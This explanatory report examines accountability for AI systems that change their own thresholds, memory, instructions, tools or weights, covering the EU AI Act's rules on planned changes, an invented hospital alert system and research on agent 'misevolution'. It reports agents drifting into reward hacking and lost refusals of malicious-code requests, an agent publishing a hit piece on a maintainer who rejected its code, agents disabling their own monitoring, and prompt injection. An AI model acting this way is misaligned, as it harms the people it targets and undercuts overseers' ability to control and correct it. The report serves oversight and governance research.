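# Accountability for AI systems that change their own operating parameters

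## What it means for a deployed AI system to change its own parameters

Most software behaves the same way until somebody edits it, but some AI systems change on their own. A fraud detector may keep learning from each week's card payments, and an assistant may keep notes about its owner and load them before every conversation, so the system people rely on in June differs from the one they started with in January. Accountability for such systems concerns who must explain a change that contributes to harm and who bears the consequences.

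The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, allows for systems that change after deployment. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The same wording appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the Act as amended in July 2026. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, ties adaptiveness to self-learning capabilities that let a system change while in use. A broader vocabulary is useful because "self-learning" doesn't quite fit an assistant that edits a text file of its own instructions, though the edit can alter its behaviour as much as retraining would.

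### Operational parameters and self-made changes

In machine learning, a "parameter" usually means a weight, a number inside a model that is set during training. A deployed system's behaviour also depends on much that is stored outside the model. An *operational parameter* is any stored value or text that affects this behaviour. The table gives a household or office example of each main kind.

| Kind of parameter | Everyday example | How the system might change it |
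|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside a phone keyboard's word-prediction model | The keyboard retrains overnight on its owner's messages and starts suggesting her street name |
| Thresholds | The spam score above which a mail program moves a message to junk | The program lowers the score after its owner deletes a run of unread newsletters |
| Instructions | The text that tells a shop's chatbot how to handle refunds | The chatbot adds a line about offering a voucher first |
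| Memory | An assistant's stored note that its owner is vegetarian | The assistant adds a note that she likes short answers |
| Tool list | The calendar and email services that an office assistant can call | The assistant installs a plug-in for booking trains |
| Permissions | A rule that the assistant must ask before spending money | The assistant switches the rule off for small purchases |
| Monitoring settings | The number of days a video doorbell keeps its recordings | The doorbell shortens the period when storage runs low |

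Each entry in the right-hand column is a *self-made change*, meaning a change to an operational parameter that the system makes after deployment without a person choosing that particular change. People usually make the choices that allow such a change. For example, an engineer wrote the keyboard's retraining routine and the owner may have switched it on, but no one picked the new weights.

The lower rows of the table mostly concern *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using tools such as files, code and web services. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that install plug-ins, rewrite their own system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before any request), start further unlisted agents, or load newly trained versions of a model. The paper focuses on permission, because an agent may have materially different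 capabilities by its next call but still act under the authorisation given to its earlier configuration. This is a good reason to count tool lists and permissions as parameters alongside weights and thresholds.

Nobody chooses the individual weights of an ordinary trained model either. Kroll (2020) points out in *Accountability in Computer Systems* that engineers turn to AI where they cannot write the rule themselves, as in recognising objects in photographs, and that a rule left to the system escapes the scrutiny a hand-written one would get. But if a model stays frozen after release, the provider can at least test the finished product before anyone depends on it. The version that someone assessed and approved, together with its measured behaviour, is the *baseline*. When a system changes its own parameters, it moves away from its baseline after the approval.

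### An invented example: the ward alert system

A hypothetical hospital system monitors patients on a general ward, estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating, and alerts staff when the estimate reaches 0.30. At approval, it caught 85% of the patients who went on to deteriorate. Each week it may raise or lower its alert threshold by up to 0.01 to keep the number of alarms manageable. Its approval allows thresholds from 0.25 to 0.35 and requires it to catch at least 80% of deteriorating patients.

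The approval lets the threshold move to reduce alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding when alarms come too often. Raising the threshold cuts the number of alarms, but the system then misses some patients it would have caught. Of every 100 patients who deteriorate, the approved version missed 15, and the approval allows up to 20. Whoever wrote the approval accepted up to five more missed patients per 100 so that nurses would still answer the alarms.

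The *permitted range* is the set of changes approved in advance. Here it has one limit on a parameter (the threshold must stay between 0.25 and 0.35) and one on behaviour (the share of patients caught must be at least 80%). The system can move the threshold to either end of its range in five weeks. Meeting the first limit doesn't guarantee meeting the second, because the share of patients caught depends on who is on the ward as well as on the threshold. If the patients changed enough, that share could fall below 80% even with the threshold well within its range.

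### Changes that come from somewhere else

The ward system's behaviour can also change when it has not altered its own parameters, and an investigator who wrongly assumes that it has will question the wrong people.

The company that built the system might release a new version. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a hiring software vendor that replaces the general-purpose model underneath its product with a newer one, which markedly changes the product's accuracy. In another variant, the customer's personnel department uses controls supplied by the vendor to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In both cases, a person decided to make the change.

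On the ward, a senior nurse with access to the settings could enter 0.33, or the weekly routine could set the same value. Patients would get the same alerts either way, and the two cases would differ only in how the number was set.

Tampering is harder to distinguish from a self-made change. An intruder could overwrite the threshold directly, but attackers often plant instructions in a web page or an email, which the agent reads and follows (a technique called prompt injection). The agent itself then installs the plug-in or edits the prompt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats this as especially dangerous because the altered agent keeps its wider powers for every later action in the session. Although the mechanism looks the same as in a self-made change, the change doesn't meet the definition because a person, the attacker, chose it.

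Finally, a system's behaviour can change because its inputs change, even if its parameters stay the same. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system grades patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them on the ward afterwards, with tighter alert thresholds for patients graded high-risk and looser ones for the rest. The provider of the grading system recalibrates it on a larger and more recent population, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives grades that follow a different pattern from the ones its makers tested it on, and it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Its thresholds vary from patient to patient, but they follow a fixed rule, so this is a change of input. In the invented ward system, by contrast, the threshold changes over time for all patients.

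Periodic retraining can be a borderline case. Suppose the personnel department periodically retrains its hiring model on the latest twelve months of applications, and nobody selects the resulting weights. The change is closer to a setting the department altered if staff start each run and review the results before using them, but it is self-made if the retraining runs on a timer and the new weights go live unattended. EU law uses a different distinction, classing certain unplanned changes as "substantial modification" regardless of who or what made them.

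### The people involved

The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the example, this is the company that sells the alert system. The *deployer* is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, here the hospital that runs it. The *user* is the individual who works with the outputs, here the nurse who receives the alerts. The *affected person* is the one the outputs concern, here the patient, who may not know that the system exists.

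This report uses "provider" and "deployer" as the AI Act defines them. The European Commission's text of the definitions has no entry for "user", and "affected persons" appears only in the definition of AI literacy. "Operator" in the Act covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, whereas journalists tend to use it for whoever runs a particular agent. The Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, so a hobbyist running an agent on a rented server may not be one.

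### Four ways of answering for harm

Suppose a patient on the ward deteriorates, no alert sounds, and the patient suffers lasting injury. People who ask who is responsible may be asking different questions.

They may be asking about *accountability*, which Kroll describes as a relationship in which one party must answer to another for certain outcomes. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) similarly describes it as giving an account of one's actions, justifying one's decisions and accepting the consequences, but acknowledges that the concept remains unsettled. The hospital might have to tell an inspector which threshold applied that night and why, and then accept any conditions the inspector imposes.

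*Moral responsibility* concerns blame. According to Kroll, a party is morally responsible only if it caused the outcome, had enough control to act differently, and acting differently would have been better. It is hard to blame a nurse who received no alert, but much easier to blame a manager who dismissed earlier reports of missed patients.

A *regulatory duty* is an obligation that the law imposes before any harm occurs, such as a duty to monitor a product after selling it. Whether a company has met the duty does not depend on whether anyone was harmed.

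Kroll describes *legal liability* as a debt owed to someone who has suffered harm, and whoever owes the debt need not be the person most at fault.

An organization can be liable for a failure even when no person or team is held directly responsible for it, and this can happen with software that never changes itself. Kroll's example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in June 1996 after software that was useful only on the ground crashed 37 seconds into the flight. The direct losses came to about $370 million. The inquiry spread responsibility across programmers, requirements engineers, testers and managers, any of whom might have exposed the fault, and nobody held an individual or a single team directly responsible. The European Space Agency was still clearly liable for the cost.

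Kroll thinks an AI system cannot itself be the accountable party. Records may describe a machine, but whoever answers for it has to be a moral agent, either a human being or a constructed person such as a company. *Designing for Accountable Agents* criticizes most research for treating AI only as an object of accountability, and proposes building agents that can give accounts and demand them from others. The two positions are more compatible than they seem. An agent might produce a useful explanation of why it changed a setting, but it has no licence to lose and no money to compensate a patient, so someone else still has to take responsibility for the explanation.

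### When nobody chose the setting and the setting is gone

When a deployed AI system changes its own parameters, the configuration that caused a harm may be one that nobody chose, and it may no longer exist when someone investigates. With other systems, investigators can usually assume that somebody decided how the system would behave and that it is still there to examine.

Alarms on the invented ward could run high for three weeks, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.33. One night a patient's predicted risk peaks at 0.32, so the system sends no alert, and the patient deteriorates. Alarms then become less frequent, and over the next month the threshold returns to 0.30. An investigator who now runs that patient's data through the system gets an alert. The investigator would naturally conclude that the system also sent one that night, and start looking for a faulty pager or a nurse who ignored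 it.

In the independently published monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) frames the problem as a question whose answer changes over time, "what setting produced this output?" The people running the system cannot answer it without a log of how the system adapted. Kriuk insists that responsibility must be assignable even when the system set its own configuration, but offers no governance scheme for assigning it.

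The hospital can reply that whoever approved thresholds from 0.25 to 0.35 also approved 0.33. This seems right, but it depends on the approver having considered how a threshold of 0.33 affects patients, and on a record that 0.33 was in force. The reply also gets weaker as more parameters change because, as Tallam (2026) warns in *Layered Mutability*, updates that each look reasonable can add up to behaviour that nobody explicitly authorised.

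A messier case arose in February 2026, when an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published a post of about 1,100 words attacking Scott Shambaugh. He had turned down code the agent submitted to Matplotlib, a popular plotting library for the Python programming language that he helps maintain. Shambaugh's later analysis, archived as the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), examines the agent's *self-description file*, a text file that an agent loads at each session, that states its role and rules, and that it may be able to edit. The file included the line "Don't stand down" and closed with "This file is yours to evolve." According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. This person also did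 not know when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech had entered the file or changed.

It is not established that the agent wrote those lines. Shambaugh gives 75% odds that it acted without direction, and within that he allows for anything from a file its owner wrote to one that drifted through the agent's own edits. He puts 20% on the owner having directed or approved the attack and 5% on a human posing as an AI. These are one man's estimates, made with no activity logs beyond what the agent did on the code-hosting site GitHub. Better evidence is unlikely to turn up. The owner deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", in the words of the agent's GitHub profile as quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*

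The text of the file survives because the owner published it, but there is no reliable history of who wrote which line and when. Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy makes little difference to the people it affects. He may be right about accountability, since the owner ran the agent in either case. But blame depends a good deal on whether the owner wrote a combative character or failed to notice one developing.

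## How systems change themselves and how the changes go wrong

MJ Rathbun, the AI agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, could edit the text file that set out its role and rules. Other systems adjust a numerical setting, save a note, write a new tool or retrain their own weights. In each case the system does a task, gets feedback and changes itself before the next task.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write this loop as a formula. Their agent has four parts that can change, θ = (M, mem, T, W): the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, which is the sequence of steps the agent follows. A finished task leaves a record of the agent's actions (τ) and some feedback (r), such as a customer's rating or the agent's own critique. An update rule f then produces the next version of the agent:

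θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Designers look for the rule that yields the most utility over a long series of tasks. Utility usually means performance on those tasks, so it doesn't include safety unless someone adds it.

Shao and colleagues use the word *misevolution* for cases where an agent's changes to itself take it in a direction nobody intended, with undesirable or harmful results. This can happen without an attacker, and to an agent that passed every safety test when it was first deployed. Developers also have little control over the training data. Engineers who fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) can include examples of safe behaviour, but an agent that learns from its own work generates its own examples.

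### Recalibration and online learning

The invented ward alert system runs the loop on a single number, its alert threshold. It takes in a week's alarm count, moves the threshold by up to 0.01, and sends more or fewer alerts the following week. Its risk model stays fixed. Other systems *recalibrate* their scores, which means rescaling them so that, for example, about 30 in every 100 patients with a score of 0.30 deteriorate.

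The ward system's weak point is that its routine counts all alarms, although the hospital wants fewer false ones. An influenza outbreak raises the count because more patients are ill, and three weeks of this could raise the threshold from 0.30 to 0.33. The system would then miss a larger share of deteriorating patients just when the ward had more of them, even though the threshold stayed within its permitted range.

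*Online learning*, in which a model updates from data that arrive while it is in use, can go wrong in a less obvious way, because the model's outputs can affect those data. Suppose the provider sold a second version of the ward system that also updated its risk model each week from the ward's own records. The system estimates a risk of 0.40 for 100 patients and triggers an alert for each. Nurses treat them early, and only 10 deteriorate, instead of the 40 who would have without early treatment. The records now show a 10% deterioration rate for such patients. If the model learns that rate, it estimates a risk of 0.10 for the next 100 similar patients, which is far below the alert threshold. The nurses get no alerts and don't treat these patients early, so 40 of them deteriorate.

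The model would eventually learn from those cases and raise its estimate again, but by then the patients would have been harmed. The nurses' good work made the records misleading, and the model matched the records as its designers intended, without any software malfunction. The designers could correct for this by logging who received early treatment, though they would still have to estimate what would have happened to those patients otherwise.

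Small numbers also cause trouble. If four patients deteriorate in a week, missing one lowers the system's catch rate for that week from 100% to 75%, so a rule that reacts to the weekly rate will mostly follow chance.

### Memory that accumulates

An agent with a memory saves a full record of each task or a short lesson from it. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. These entries can change the model's answers a great deal, even though its weights stay the same.

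In the misevolution study, Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts. They ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large coding model, for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. They then gave it RedCode-Gen, a safety test of 160 requests for malicious code. Adding the strategies to the agent's prompt lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%.

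Refusals fell from 159 of 160 requests to 87, while the number of requests that counted as successful attacks rose from one (0.6%) to 33 (20.6%). In the remaining 40 cases, the agent did not refuse, but its output did not count as a success. The strategies came from fixing ordinary bugs, so nobody had taught the agent anything about malware.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relies too heavily on past experience and doesn't reflect on whether it applies. But the experiment compares a prompt full of coding strategies with a prompt that has none, and perhaps any long text about getting coding tasks done would make the model more compliant. A third condition, with text of the same length from some other source, would separate the two explanations. Either way, the person who has to answer for the agent faces the same problem, because the agent was safe when someone tested it without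 a memory and much less safe once it had one.

Memory can also lead an agent to follow shortcuts that were associated with past success, even when they work against the user or the business. The study calls this *deployment-time reward hacking*. To test for it, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a user with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breaths.

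None of the tested models made an unsafe choice without the histories, but with them, leading 2025 models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the historically successful but harmful action in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as the automated judge, though a human judged the answers too.

Because the researchers wrote these histories by hand, the result shows how models respond to a skewed memory, not how often memories become skewed. In a second experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B filled its own memory while handling 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then became sharply less safe. The researchers found in the logs that, some time after round 50, the agent had granted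 an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

Ten queries are a coarse measure because each one counts for ten percentage points, and the timing of a collapse in one simulated shop doesn't show when one would happen elsewhere. The cause is still instructive, because no one wrote a rule about offering refunds to people who hadn't asked for them, and a manager could trace the habit only by reading the memory and noticing what followed one generous rating.

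### Self-description files that the agent edits

A self-description file can affect behaviour more directly than memory, because the agent loads it in every session, whatever the task. Tallam compares such a file to a constitution. An agent that loads a sentence saying it means to be bolder may act on it immediately, unlike a person, who can write the same sentence and remain timid. If the agent can also edit the file, its edits become instructions in every later session.

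The AI agent MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run such agents on their own computers. According to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, OpenClaw's standard template for the file already contains the line "This file is yours to evolve", so the person who ran the agent did not have to come up with the invitation to edit it.

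The operator gave the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched it between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. The Decoder reports that the agent also had instructions to set up scheduled jobs to check for mentions on GitHub, find software projects, write code and submit it. The operator's messages were mostly a few words long, such as a question about what code the agent had fixed.

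Shambaugh writes in his first blog post about the affair that Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteer maintainers had been struggling with a surge of poor code from AI tools, so they required each change to have a human who understood it. They had also reserved this task for new programmers. Shambaugh closed the agent's submission as a matter of routine. The agent then searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and published its attack.

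The agent reported the negative reactions to the operator, who claims to have replied only that it should act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

The file contains plain-English instructions for the agent to have strong opinions, be brief, use humour and swear where it fits. It also describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". The only two limits are on being unpleasant and leaking private information, and everything else is explicitly allowed. The file contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

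The operator could not say when some of the file's lines were written, and assumed that the file had drifted after an early decision to connect the agent to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If so, a model wrote at least part of the combative character, possibly influenced by other agents' posts.

This calls for caution, partly because the operator has an obvious interest in blaming the software. The file also contains an instruction for the agent to tell its user whenever it changes the file, so if the agent made the edits and followed that instruction, the operator had a chance to object. The sentence describing the agent as a programming god begins with "Your a", a mistake more typical of a person than of a language model. That is weak evidence that a person wrote the sentence, and it concerns only one line.

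Shambaugh has described how the agent's own edits might have produced the attack. In his scenario, an agent starts out as a specialist in scientific programming, builds an identity around that role, and treats a rejected submission as an attack on that identity. The Decoder quotes him calling this "100% possible". It is possible, but the agent could also have reacted this way if the operator had written every word of the file.

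### Tools and workflows that the agent writes for itself

A coding agent that needs to unpack an archive can write a small program to do it, save the program as a tool, and use it again the following week. The agent gets faster, but any flaw in the tool remains. A flaw that was harmless on the first job may cause damage on the next if the archive comes from a stranger who designed it to overwrite files outside the intended folder.

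Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks on this pattern, each around a different type of security weakness, and tested eight models on them. The first task in a pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to make a tool, while the second put the tool in a risky setting. The agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. (The figure of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the worst model's result, not the average.) Each pair accounts for four percentage points of a model's result, so small differences between models mean little.

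Only about half of the failures came from faulty tools. The agent wrote a faulty tool in 34.5% of all tasks. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, usually by skipping a safety check. Inspecting each new tool would not catch this second group of failures. In another example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

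Agents can also take tools from the internet. To test this, the researchers hid malicious code in eight popular software projects, made 371 infected samples, and asked agents running on six models to turn each one into a tool. Qwen3-235B refused the most samples, at 7.28%, and two other models refused only one each (0.27%). When the researchers added an instruction to judge a project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe, refusals rose to 69% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These were the largest improvements in the study, but both models still let through about three in ten infected samples.

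It is debatable whether adopting an infected tool counts as a self-made change. An attacker wrote the hidden code, but nobody decided that this agent should install it. An investigator would have to identify both the attacker and the people who let the agent install software unsupervised.

An agent's workflow can change too. AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows, tries variations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Shao and colleagues gave it a one-step workflow, in which Qwen2.5-72B simply wrote an answer, and let it improve the workflow over 20 rounds of ordinary programming problems. In the winning version, the model wrote three answers independently and a final step combined them into one. Nothing about this looks dangerous, and people often use the same technique to improve accuracy.

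On the 160 malicious requests, however, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The researchers traced the drop in refusals to the final step, which tended to select the more detailed answer, such as a fully working malicious program over a harmless simulation.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of attempts may matter as well. If each of three attempts independently had a 36.3% chance of ending in refusal, and the final step always selected an answer over a refusal, the workflow would end in refusal only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, because three attempts by one model at one request are hardly independent. But a workflow that makes several attempts and keeps the fullest answer will tend to discard refusals, even if nobody intended it to.

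AI systems can also change their own safeguards while doing other tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring over them during routine coding work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Weight updates from the system's own data

A model can also generate its own training data and use it to update its own weights. In Absolute-Zero, a training method from 2025, one model invents coding problems and then tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter runs the code and checks the results. The model earns rewards for inventing problems it can learn from and for solving them correctly, and the training uses no outside data.

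Shao and colleagues compared four Absolute-Zero models with the versions they started from. They also tested two other systems, AgentGen and SEAgent. AgentGen creates simulated environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on them. SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, finds where it failed a task and practises on similar tasks. The researchers cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, another self-improving agent from 2025, but did not test it.

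The researchers tested the Absolute-Zero models on several sets of harmful requests, including the 400 in HarmBench and more than 21,000 in SALAD-Bench, and tested AgentGen's model on 2,000 test cases for agents. Every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe. The researchers also ran Absolute-Zero themselves for 200 training steps, testing it every ten, and the share of safe answers fell gradually throughout. This decline was slower than that of the customer-service agent, which went wrong within a few rounds because of its memory.

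SEAgent became less safe in most of the risk categories that the researchers measured. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites (fake pages used to steal passwords), but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the pages. This is an example of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses an old skill, in this case caution, while learning a new one.

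The decline occurred even when the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that safety training is shallow, because developers add it late, and that training on anything else erodes it. If so, filtering the training data for harmful content is not enough, since there may be none to remove.

Tallam worries more broadly about systems that train on their own outputs. Such a system may grow more consistent with itself while outside correction influences it less and less. Absolute-Zero does get outside correction from the Python interpreter, but the interpreter only checks whether code gives the right result, so the model is steadily corrected on accuracy and not at all on safety.

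### What the fixes recovered, and what the tests leave open

Shao and colleagues tried a simple fix for each kind of decline. They told agents with memories to treat past experience as a reference and make an independent decision. In the AFlow workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the final step. They gave one of the Absolute-Zero models a short round of safety training after its self-training.

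| What they measured | Before the change | After the change | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent: malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent: malicious requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agents with skewed histories: unsafe choices, on average | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| AFlow workflow: malicious requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow workflow: malicious requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
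| Absolute-Zero, 7-billion-parameter base model: safe answers | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |

In the first five rows, the fixes reversed between a fifth and two-fifths of the decline. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers recommend an automatic scan at creation and a check by another model at each reuse, but they did not test either.

Deleting the memory would have worked better than any instruction in these experiments, since the weights had not changed. It would also have removed whatever the agent had learned about its job, so a business that bought an agent because it learns will be reluctant to erase its memory.

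These numbers don't measure how often commercial products go wrong. The researchers built their agents from published methods, and a commercial product may have filters, human approvals or account limits that these agents lacked. Or, as MJ Rathbun's case suggests, it may have none of these. Some of the Absolute-Zero models began as base models, which had not yet been trained to behave as assistants, so they had less caution to lose than a finished product would. The AFlow agent refused barely a third of malicious requests even before anything changed.

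The harmful requests were also blunt, and most test sets were small. In most experiments, another AI model decided what counted as unsafe. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist these effects better or worse. Shao and colleagues call for larger tests in realistic settings and note that they did not study outcomes such as amplified social bias and wasted resources.

In the study's controlled comparisons, four kinds of change meant to improve performance each made agents less safe. For three of them, this happened in at least one case where nobody had supplied harmful material. A provider can therefore no longer assume that a safety test of the original version covers later ones. The provider would have to measure how large the effect is in a particular product.

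### Five layers, and how hard each is to govern

Tallam offers a way to compare such different changes. She divides an agent that persists between sessions into five layers and scores each layer between 0 and 1 for *observability* (how easily people can see its state) and *reversibility* (how easily they can undo a change to it).

| Layer | What it contains | How people can examine it | Observability | Reversibility | Governance load |
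|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General abilities from the first, longest stage of training | Only through behaviour | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | Later training in how to behave and what to refuse | Only through behaviour | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | Self-description files and role prompts | By reading and comparing versions | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Memory | Stored experience and the rules for retrieving it | By reading the contents, though not their influence | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
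| Weight changes | Retraining driven by the agent's own behaviour | Mainly by testing behaviour and keeping earlier copies | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The last column combines these scores with two others. One is the rate at which the layer changes, and the other is its *coupling*, or how strongly a change in it affects what happens downstream:

governance load = rate of change × coupling × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (observability + 0.05)

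The 0.05 keeps the result from becoming extremely large when observability is close to zero. For memory, Tallam sets the rate of change at 0.70 and the coupling at 0.80, which gives 0.70 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) ÷ (0.55 + 0.05) = 0.364 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.61. The self-description file has the highest rate of change, 1.00, but the lowest load, because people can read it and change it back.

Tallam chose all of these values to illustrate her framework and did not measure them in any system. The ranking is less reliable than the two decimal places make it look. If the observability of weight changes were 0.30 instead of 0.15, their load would fall from 0.90 to 0.51 and memory would be the harder layer to govern. The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. A change deserves more attention if it happens often, affects a lot, is hard to undo and is hard to see.

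The scheme also has no obvious place for some of the parameters that matter here, such as alert thresholds and tools that an agent has written, which are not self-descriptions, memories or weights. One could still score them on the same four properties. The ward system's threshold would score well on observability and reversibility, because it is a single number that a nurse can read and reset, provided that someone checks it while it is still in force.

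Tallam's more important point is that the layers affect one another. A new line in a self-description file changes what the agent pays attention to, which changes what it stores in memory, which may later become training data. She calls the result a ratchet because reversing the first change helps less as its effects spread, and her small rollback experiment is consistent with this. Slow review is therefore a risk in itself. A hospital or shop that inspects its agent's instructions every quarter will learn little about a memory that changes every day.

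The Matplotlib case shows that a high observability score guarantees little. MJ Rathbun's character was defined in a plain text file, in the layer that Tallam rates as the easiest to inspect and nearly the easiest to restore. The operator could have compared the file with the previous day's version on any day, but only with an earlier copy and a reason to look. By their own account, the operator gave the agent very little guidance, and they could not say afterwards where its most combative lines had come from.

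## Approving a range of changes before deployment

Nobody had assessed MJ Rathbun's character before the agent started work, so there was no approved version to compare its later edits with. A medical device maker usually has to get its product assessed before selling it. If the device can change itself, the assessor could forbid every change, but that would defeat the purpose of buying a system that learns. The assessor could instead require a new assessment after each change, which might mean 52 assessments a year for the invented ward alert system.

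The alternative is to approve a set of future changes together with the first version. The provider describes what may change, how far and under what conditions. A change that fits the description can then take effect without another approval. The ward system's permitted range works this way, with limits of 0.25 and 0.35 on the threshold and 80% on the catch rate.

### When a learned change counts as planned

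The EU's AI Act allows a range of changes to be approved before deployment through its definition of *substantial modification*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of Article 3(23). A change counts as a substantial modification only if it comes after the system has reached the market or entered service and was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". It must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or change the purpose for which the system was assessed.

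A *conformity assessment* is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the requirements for such systems, which include risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems include many medical devices, as well as software for uses such as recruitment and education.

Article 43(4) applies the definition of substantial modification to systems that keep learning. CERRE explains that a change to such a system or its performance does not count as one if the provider determined it in advance, covered it in the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The change must also stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

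The provider can determine in advance the limits on the ward's threshold and the routine that moves it. It cannot predict each new setting, since nobody could have known that an influenza outbreak would push the threshold to 0.33 in a particular week. The exception would be useless if "determined in advance" required such predictions.

Here is how the rules would probably apply to some events on the invented ward, assuming the alert system is a high-risk medical device.

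| What happens | Did the plan cover it? | Effect | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weekly routine raises the threshold to 0.33, and the system still catches over 80% of deteriorating patients | Yes | Stays within the approved limits | No |
| The routine raises the threshold to 0.34, which lowers the catch rate to 78% | No, because the catch rate is below its limit | Less accurate | Probably |
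| The provider changes the colours on the alert screen | No | None, if nurses can read it as easily | No |
| The hospital starts using the system on a children's ward | No | New purpose | Probably |
| The threshold stays at 0.30, but the mix of patients changes and the catch rate falls to 78% | Nothing in the system changed | Less accurate | No |

It makes more sense to treat a change as "foreseen" only if the assessment accepted it, and the assessment didn't accept this fall in the catch rate. The provider might object to the second result, since it set the 80% limit because it foresaw that the rate could fall. But if predicting a change were enough, a provider could escape reassessment by listing everything that might go wrong.

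Patients in the last row are no safer than those in the second, yet the rule on modification doesn't apply because the system hasn't changed, though the provider must still monitor its product. Any scheme built around changes has this limitation, since the catch rate is what matters to patients.

The definition also covers improvements, since a change can "affect" compliance by improving it. CERRE notes that a substantial modification could even make a high-risk system no longer high-risk. A provider whose model unexpectedly became more accurate might therefore, in principle, need a new assessment. An unexplained improvement should still be checked, because a better average can hide a decline for a smaller group.

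### What happens when a change was not planned

Under Article 43(4) and Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, a substantially modified product counts as a new AI system and needs a new conformity assessment. A hospital or other third party that makes such a modification also takes on the provider's duties.

The new assessment does not have to repeat every test. The AI Act takes its idea of substantial modification from general EU product law, and according to the European Commission's 2022 guide to that law, known as the Blue Guide, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. If the ward system's threshold went outside its range, the provider would have to retest the catch rate and the number of alarms, but probably not the battery in the bedside monitor.

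The procedure suits lasting changes. A new software version stays in place while the assessor examines it, but a fault might raise the ward's threshold to 0.36 for a week, and the threshold could be back at 0.35 before anyone had arranged an assessment. The hospital would still have used an unapproved configuration, and the legal remedy would come too late to protect that week's patients. For short-lived changes, preventing the system from leaving its range matters more than assessing it afterwards.

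### What a change control plan has to settle

Manufacturers call the document that describes future changes a *change control plan*. For the ward system, it would name the alert threshold as the only setting that may change, state the size of each weekly step and the limits on its total movement, and explain how the provider will measure the catch rate. It would also have to specify what happens when the threshold reaches a limit, for example that it stays at 0.35 and a person gets a message.

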